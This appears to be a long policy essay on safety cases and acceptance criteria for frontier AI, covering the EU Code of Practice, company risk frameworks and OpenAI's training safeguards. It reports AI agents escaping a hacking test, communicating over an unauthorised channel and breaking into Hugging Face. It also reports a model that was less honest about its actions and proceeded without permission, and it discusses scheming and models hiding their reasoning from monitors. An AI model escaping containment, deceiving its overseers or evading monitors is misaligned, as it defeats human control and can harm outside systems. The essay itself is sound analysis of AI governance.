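For a smaller system, a developer can use the existing human process to set the pass mark. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI and a person replacing two people in evaluating bids for contracts. Nobody knows the right score for a bid, so the test was whether the new pair disagreed more often than the old one. Over 200 artificial cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 per cent lower for the new pair. That is a difference of less than half a case, so it is better evidence that the new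 process is no worse than that it is slightly better. The rule resembles the French one for railways and has the same weakness, which is that a new system can pass with the same faults as the old one.

### When inability runs out

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would soon stop being the main kind. If models keep improving, they will eventually cross the capability thresholds that developers use to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, or that it reliably behaves well despite its abilities. Buhl and colleagues said neither argument yet had well-established methods.

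Later work has moved away from assuming that models are incapable of serious harm. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that a training method had cut the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer would not need to make that argument about a model that was unable to scheme. By April 2026 Barrett and colleagues started from the premise that AI systems could already cause significant harm. A developer may still be able to argue soundly that a particular model is unable to cause a particular harm, but can no longer presume it for the most capable models.

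DeepMind's safety case could also stop being valid as the company improves its models. The case relies on models lacking situational awareness and stealth, but situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve them. Barrett and colleagues want such a case to state what observation would invalidate it.

### The critique from York

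Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think the problem starts earlier. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they say that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They work at the University of York, where engineers developed Goal Structuring Notation.

One criticism of draft safety cases for AI is that they argue for safety only at the point of deployment. A developer trains a model, tests it, and claims that it is safe because the tests found nothing alarming. In aerospace, engineers make an engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe. Under the same approach, an AI developer would have to justify what it left out of the training data, how it trained the model, and what it planned to do after release.

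Feakins and colleagues object that draft safety cases skip the usual analysis of hazards. Many consider only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that learns the wrong goal has the same fault whether it causes a small harm or a large one. They ask whether the fault becomes a hazard only when the harm is catastrophic, and who decides. They want regulators, users and developers to agree on how much remaining risk to tolerate.

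Their own example is a diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events beneath it are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that the developer controls each through measures during development, during deployment and afterwards, and cite existing research as evidence at each stage.

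The draft safety case for weapons also sets out the steps for reducing risk in order. The training data contains dangerous knowledge, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept the risks that remain, including that training on human ratings makes the model flatter its users more.

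This is a better record of decisions than a test score alone, and a reviewer could ask at each step why the developer did not do more. However, the worked steps do not set a level of remaining risk at which the owner would have to refuse. The paper suggests the principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, partly to deal with the problem that human extinction seems infinitely severe. The principle does not solve this problem, because if the harm is infinite, every measure that lowers its probability is justified, including never releasing the model.

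Buhl and colleagues had already answered part of the critique in 2024. They describe a safety case as a living document that the developer should sketch while designing the model, to help choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, and to identify missing evidence. They also recommend updating the case after release, and note that nuclear regulators comment on early drafts. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but find it brief.

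They make a similar concession to Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, whose *Safety Cases* discusses risk assessment and steps developers can take before deployment. But they criticise Hilton and colleagues for proposing a separate safety case for the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the others. Hilton and colleagues could reply that an early case lets a reviewer reject the argument before the expensive work begins, which is also the purpose of Kelly's preliminary safety case. The two positions are compatible if the later case rechecks the assumptions it takes from the earlier one.

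Someone making an inability argument can also reply that if a model really cannot help with an attack, it hardly matters how the developer trained it. This is logically sound, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the tests. Barrett and colleagues argue that when nobody understands a model's inner workings, tests alone cannot justify a decision with such high stakes. This lack of understanding also limits the York remedy. An aerospace engineer can usually explain how a design decision makes an engine safer, whereas an AI developer often has to test the model to find out what a change in training did. Evidence from development would help most where it concerns things the developer controls directly, such as which data it removed.

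### Bounding a general-purpose model

Inability arguments are also attractive because they require almost no description of the operating context. If a model cannot help with a cyberattack in any setting, the developer does not have to say who will use it or for what. Once the model can help, the developer must describe its users and safeguards, and a general-purpose model has no natural limits to describe. A user can take a chatbot out of its context by typing a different question, whereas the trolley left its context only when a porter took it upstairs.

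Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody could assess the risk of general models without defined limits on their use, because they had too many possible applications. She proposed adapting the operational design domain from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. For a car, these might be motorways in dry weather. For a language model, the description could name an application, its users and the kinds of input expected. An auditor could then look for hazards within those limits and for ways the system might end up operating outside them.

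*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It recommends simpler models for many safety-critical jobs, where engineers can design the rest of the system around a known function. That is good advice for a hospital or a railway, but it doesn't help anyone judge a general model that millions of people already use.

Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case to cover an open-ended context, defined by who can use the model and how rather than by a list of tasks. They concede that nobody can assess every scenario in such a context, and suggest that developers may have to write narrower cases for particular applications. A narrow context must be enforceable. A developer that excludes medical diagnosis from its case may need to show how it will stop people from asking the model for a diagnosis. It cannot withdraw a model that it has published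 for anyone to download.

A company that uses a model can draw the boundary of a safety case more easily than the company that made it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example case for a firm called RobotCorp, whose coding agent runs on Gemini 2.5. The case covers the model as RobotCorp has configured it, with its surrounding software and its permissions to write and submit changes to code. The base model as Google supplies it, the internet and the law are outside the boundary, and the case relies on them but does not assure them.

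This gives the reviewer a definite system to examine but requires one large assumption about the supplier's model. DeepMind's safety case could not support that assumption as it stands, because it dealt only with scheming and only with internal deployment. RobotCorp would be relying on it outside its stated context.

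## Acceptance criteria that AI developers write for themselves

Google DeepMind wrote the safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro and also chose the test it had to pass. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) still lets developers do this, but it now sets rules for how they justify the test and whom they must tell. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

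Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months and revised it after comments from developers and civil society. Its safety chapter covers systemic risk, which comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

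### What a signatory commits to

A signatory first adopts a framework, a standing document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a template for one, with example wording and blanks for the developer to fill in. Before it releases a model, the signatory then has to:

1. identify the systemic risks, including four that the Code lists for everyone: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model;
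2. write scenarios of how each risk could cause harm, and test the model;
3. estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
4. compare the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework, after allowing a safety margin;
5. release the model if the risks are acceptable, or else add safeguards and start again.

For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For example, if a developer uses the puzzle test from the cyberattack template and starts its tiers at scores of 20, 40 and 60, it must define a fourth tier once a model scores 60. The developer must also forecast when a model will reach the next tier, and justify how its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

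The safety margin has to allow for weak testing, improvements after the test, and safeguards that fail. In the template example, the model scored 33 against a maximum passing score of 40, but a second team with better tools could have raised the score to 44. A developer that knew better testing tends to add 11 points could have lowered the maximum to 29, and the model would have failed on the first test. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

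Under Commitment 4, signatories will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The passive wording leaves out who determines this. It is the signatory, using criteria that it wrote. The five kinds of starting point divide as follows:

| Starting point | Who fixes it under the Code |
|---|---|
| Operating context | The developer, which must describe how it expects people to use the model and build it into other systems |
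| Factual assumptions | The developer, which must state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold |
| Admissible evidence | Mainly the Code, which requires state-of-the-art tests, risk modelling and random samples of the model's answers |
| Risk tolerance | The developer, which must justify it |
| Roles and rules for reopening | The Code |

The rules for reopening an assessment are unusually thorough. A signatory must update its report on a model if, for example, further training changes what the model can do, people start using it differently, a serious incident occurs, or better test methods show that the assessment was wrong. If the signatory itself changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A rule like this would have required Boeing to reassess MCAS fully after raising the limit on how far it could move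 the stabilizer.

Frontier AI therefore has more agreed procedure than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The main gap is risk tolerance. Public bodies have at least published figures for it in nuclear power, rail and aviation.

### What the Commission can do about a weak criterion

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may have the criterion for only about a week before a model's release. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release, then give the Office an unredacted copy within five working days. The report explaining why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable is due by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim one.

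The Code doesn't require the Office to approve either document, so an AI developer may find out that the Office considers its criterion too weak only when the model is already in use. A drug company, by contrast, can learn whether FDA accepts its trial design within about 45 days, before the trial starts.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still challenge a signatory that has completed every step.

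ONR can tell a licensee that its reactor exceeds the basic safety level. The Commission has no figure of its own, so it would have to argue that the developer's justification fails or that the developer's criterion is not "appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice, and defines best practice as whatever developers of the models it covers accept as best. If they all adopted lax tiers, the Commission could not show that any one developer's were worse than its peers'. It could still argue from the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code calls for that kind of interpretation.

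Arguing on the merits takes skilled staff. In a statement published with the Code and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

### Tiers of ability and levels of risk

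Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argue that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Signatories to the Code can largely avoid that decision, because its rule on criteria requires tiers of model capability but makes estimates of risk optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) nevertheless lists the rule under the heading "Setting a Risk Tolerance".

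A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm, such as American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. They tend to leave out circumstances outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it.

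Suppose a developer moves a model into a higher tier once beginners who use it succeed in 5 per cent of their attacks on small businesses. Its new model reaches 4 per cent and stays in the lower tier. If beginners attempt 500 attacks a year, 20 succeed. The developer then makes the model free, and attempts rise to 10,000, of which 400 succeed. The model's ability has not changed, so it stays in the same tier, but it now contributes to 20 times as many successful attacks.

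Capability thresholds have the practical advantage that a developer can measure an ability before release, but can only guess how many people will attempt an attack. Amarin chose to measure triglycerides for a similar reason. Neither measurement helps much without good evidence that it predicts the harm.

The Code tries to use both approaches. It requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a major advance, because developers typically only compare test scores with capability thresholds. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must then compare their risk estimates with the predefined tiers. But the estimates measure harm and the tiers measure capability, so the developer's justification has to explain how the two are related.

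The estimate may also be vague. The Code accepts ratings in words and gives "probability: unlikely" as an example. Two developers could both file that rating for an event that would kill 1,000 people, one meaning a yearly chance of 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year in the first case and one in the second.

### What developers count as severe

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the EU Code and a Californian law. Under this framework, a single incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which sets a much higher threshold. The table applies four documents from three companies to a hypothetical attack that kills 80 people and does little other damage.

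| Document | What counts as severe harm | The attack that kills 80 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Severe |
| xAI, framework of August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Not severe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not severe |
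| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 of September 2025 | Not defined | Unclear |

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it also serves to develop the science. The lower figures may come from California's definition, which the newer document has to cover.

None of these documents gives a probability of severe harm that the company would accept. ONR's test for large accidents combines a size (100 deaths or more) with a frequency. OpenAI does say it estimates probability and severity for three of the four risks.

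OpenAI's public framework sorts models into three tiers for each risk. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods. A Tier 2 model lets small groups run attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. These descriptions are useful, but two testers could disagree about which targets count as "reasonably well-defended".

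OpenAI decides which tier a model has reached in two steps. It first runs automated tests with cutoff scores fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". The company therefore keeps most of its discretion over high-scoring models, where the decision matters most. Its stated practice is cautious, though. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out.

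OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although this is one of the four risks listed in the Code. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may address these risks better than tests before release. The public framework also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the Office may have seen tiers that the public has not.

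### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference in risk between releasing it and some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that these developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

Suppose a company tests its new model with 100 beginners, who try to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for making a biological weapon. With the new model, 34 succeed. The company's rule is to accept a model if it adds no more than 10 successes to the baseline.

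| Baseline | Successes with the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10 | 24 | Unacceptable |
| The company's previous model | 28 | 6 | Acceptable |
| A competitor's best model | 32 | 2 | Acceptable |

The model, the beginners and the limit are the same in every row. OpenAI's tier for biological and chemical threats uses the baseline in the top row, which compares a model against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Under other baselines, the company could have reached a score of 34 in small steps. If its earlier models scored 16, 22 and 28, each would have scored 6 more than the one before and passed. Against the 2021 baseline, the model that scored 22 would already have failed.

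European railways also compare new systems with old ones, but the French rule allows no added risk, so a series of changes cannot make the railway more dangerous. Under a rule that allows a small increase each time, the increases can add up. Researchers whom Ziosi and colleagues cite compare this to a frog that does not notice the water getting hotter.

A good argument for the competitor baseline is that if anyone can already use the competitor's model, people who want help with a weapon will use that one, so withholding the new model prevents at most 2 successes in 100. The 2021 baseline would rule out a new model that scored 22, even if every attacker already had something better. It's also getting hard to test, because today's beginners have learned from AI tools and ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers.

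But the competitor can make the same argument, so each company can use the other's model as a reason to release its own, even though withdrawing both would bring the figure back towards 10. The argument also assumes that the competitor will leave its model as it is. If the competitor added safeguards that cut successes among beginners using its model to 12, the new model would add 22 and fail without having changed.

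Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had developed a model with the same dangerous abilities but without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

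### Changing a criterion after publishing it

Developers also change their frameworks, sometimes without explanation. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds, and they were only a draft, but the sequence makes it hard to trust that they constrained the company.

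Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. Version 2.0 described a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" as the baseline instead. Suppose that progress ran at a pace of 1 in 2020 to 2024 and 1.5 in the two years after that, and that AI tools then raise it to 2.1. Under the old wording, the pace has more than doubled. Compared with the most recent two years, which could also count as "historical", it has risen by only 40 per cent.

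Anthropic made a larger change. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like marginal risk, this makes one developer's duty depend on what others do. Stelling and colleagues contrast the change with xAI's and DeepMind's because Anthropic published extensive reasons for it.

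When a company publishes its reasons for changing its framework, outsiders can judge whether it has learned something or found its promise inconvenient. The EU Code now requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks, and OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasons for material changes within 30 days. But recording or publishing reasons does not stop a company from making the change. In an American drug trial, by contrast, a company that substantially alters the protocol without the FDA's consent loses the benefit of its agreement with the agency.

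California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The law defines the catastrophic risks that a framework must cover but lets developers choose their own acceptance criteria, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to fine than one that promises to keep successful misuse below 1 per cent. The European rules are better in this respect because signatories must also justify their criteria, and a vague criterion is difficult to justify.

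### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed what these frameworks commit companies to do. They covered the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One researcher gave each criterion an initial score from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

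| Company | Overall | Risk analysis, including tolerance | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company would reach only 39 per cent, which suggests that some necessary methods may not exist yet.

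The results on risk tolerance were especially poor. Meta did best with 22 per cent, mainly because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company paired the severity of a harm with a probability it would accept, and none explained how it set its tolerance. OpenAI, unusually, gave a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. The threshold would be met if, for several months, gains as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

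The scores measure what the companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The study also credits a company for having a threshold without judging whether it is low enough to be useful.

The benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, who adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos also co-wrote the study, so the scores partly reflect how far companies agree with his view of good risk management. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

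Some of the documents have also changed since the study. It scored Anthropic's version 2.2, not the later version that dropped the pause, and it assessed OpenAI before the company published its newer framework. The scores are a good guide to what companies were willing to promise by late 2025, but not to how they compare today.

### Should developers set their own criteria?

The main argument for letting developers write their own criteria is that the science is immature and the models change quickly, so a number in a law can go out of date within a few years. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations covered a handful of models when legislators adopted it. The Code's lead drafters wrote it for 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

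Companies that write their own criteria can also try different approaches. In the SaferAI study, the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leaders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

Critics reply that the developer has too much to gain from a lenient criterion. The developer knows the test results before anyone else and can rewrite the criterion between models, and few companies have anyone inside who can overrule a commercial decision. In the SaferAI study, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. If developers also measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

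The argument that the science is immature is strongest for measurement. Nobody knows exactly how a score on a set of puzzles relates to attacks on a power grid, and a regulator that fixed the pass mark today would probably get it wrong. But the argument is much weaker for risk tolerance. A society has to use its values to decide how many deaths, and at what probability, it will accept in return for the benefits of AI. Better tests will not settle that question, and AI developers have no special expertise in it.

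Ziosi and colleagues, who sort open problems by cause, identify three in setting acceptance criteria: tying the criteria to actual harms, measuring risk in a way that shows when it is building up across the industry, and weighing competing aims under great uncertainty. They classify the second as a shortcoming of implementation and the other two as a poor fit with established risk management or a challenge to it. They attribute none of the three to a lack of scientific consensus. They don't propose solutions, but they cite suggestions that the public or panels of affected groups should help set the criteria.

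Self-set criteria would also be more credible if developers fixed them earlier. The Code's deadline of two weeks before release probably falls after most of the testing, when the developer already knows how its model will score. A signatory could send its tiers, safety margin and baseline to the AI Office before the final round of tests, and agree not to loosen them for that model without a reason like those that allow FDA to withdraw an agreement. The developer could still use its previous models' scores to choose a pass mark that it expected to meet, but it could no longer change the mark after seeing the result. The Office would also have more than a week to object.

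## Safety cases for AI training and proposals for shared thresholds

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when a large group of its agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. Release criteria could not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test run before any release.

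### The assumption that the agents were isolated

The evaluation rested on the assumption that the agents could not reach anything outside it. People who believe this have little reason to ask what the agents might try to do, because an isolated agent can do no harm.

The assumption was especially fragile in a hacking test, because isolation holds only against agents that cannot break out, and the test was measuring how good they were at breaking into things. Suppose agents try to escape in one run in ten and succeed in one attempt in 100. Over 500 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 39 per cent. If a more capable model succeeds in one attempt in 20, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, even though the test environment is the same.

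OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety rules. Under one new rule, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas on European railways, once a company has declared its hazards under control, the burden is on whoever wants to stop.

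A rule like this can take a lot of staff time and computing. If agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten but flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions, staff face about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. OpenAI passes concerns to automated investigators before people see them, and estimates that monitoring uses an extra 20 per cent of the computing used by the activity it monitors. When most alarms are false, a team under time pressure will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, so it helps to set the rule beforehand.

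About a month later, the isolation failed again when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

### Guidelines for a training run

In late September OpenAI published guidelines on what its teams should document before a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automated, rewards good attempts. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the guidelines' headings, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not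 the use of a finished model by staff or customers.

They ask a team to cover four subjects:

- Alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. The team reviews the training data, corrects graders that reward cheating, studies earlier runs and tests the model under worst-case conditions. It also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets thresholds that block progress.
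- Containment. The team repeatedly attacks its own test environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and closes the gaps it finds.
- Monitoring. A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Records of what the agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- Remaining risk, meaning what the safeguards do not remove.

Automated graders are not allowed to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If the model were rewarded for its reasoning, it could learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss the misbehavior.

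The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This gives someone the job of doubting the claim, which nobody did for the Nimrod. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve, and each has a veto if all three must agree. Thezvi would like others to have vetoes too, including the board and members of the technical staff, because the three approvers are at a similar level of management.

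After an incident, the company investigates the cause, escalates according to severity and discloses what happened. Thezvi thinks an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is a near miss, and the Nimrod's owners did not treat decades of fuel leaks as a warning. He distrusts listing risks, because a list covers only what its writers thought of. He doubts that the whole package would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but considers it far better than current practice.

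Neither thezvi nor The Indian Express mentions a rule on what voids a safety case. An automatic pause is no substitute for one, because it responds to bad behaviour, not to changes in the case's premises. Suppose the three approvers accept a run with 50 kinds of task, and in the second week the team adds another kind that gives the model new tools. If the model behaves well, the pause is not triggered, and the run continues in a form nobody approved. Boeing's increase to the limit on MCAS went through in much the same way.

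### One company on both sides

The guidelines define much of what is expected on evidence and roles. They also require a team to support its claim of containment with the results of attacks on its own systems, rather than assume containment. Neither account of the guidelines reports a limit on the remaining risk, so the tolerable level appears to depend on the approvers' judgement.

OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and invited comments. Its researchers put forward the argument and its executives accept it, so the proponent, the reviewer and any dissenter share an employer, a budget and a release schedule. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling confidential information. The Wall Street Journal reports that they allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three believe the real reason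 was their advocacy for safety. OpenAI denies this, says there was a further breach of trust, and says it strongly supports the steps on open discussion and safety auditing that they called for in an open letter. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals may make a researcher more careful about what to include in the next pre-mortem.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure that the model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. The company says the July incident showed that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now regards training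 without live internet access as the responsible approach, and has teams of its strongest models try to break the containment.

This account defines the operating context of a training run more firmly than before, but it is less definite about the reviewer. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was less honest about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last would resemble the French railway rule. OpenAI has not said whether it set such a rule before seeing the results. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision to hold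 the model back as part of the normal course of business.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan began with outside evaluators who would have "employee-like access" to each company and check whether it followed its own safety practices. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

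OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce looks for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will test four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

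1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to a small safety case, and it depends heavily on the last claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no problems in tests or internal use may only show that it hid its reasoning well. Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine the claims and will publish two reports that also list the questions it could not assess.

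Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may report that it declined.

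Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

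Von Arx's objection matters most for unstated assumptions. An assessor who receives the documents relevant to a claim can check that claim, but employees chatting are more likely to mention a premise that nobody wrote down. The Nimrod's aircrew had that kind of knowledge but took no part in its safety case. OpenAI's arrangement is still an improvement on QinetiQ's role, because each assessor has a defined task and can publish its findings. OpenAI continues to decide whether to go ahead with a run.

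### Perplexity as a common yardstick

An assessor at one company cannot determine what its competitors tolerate. The US government has already received requests to release models when it had no criterion for judging them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House official, complained that a nominally voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. It predicted that every request would be refused. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but a reviewer without a criterion still has no good basis for approving a request.

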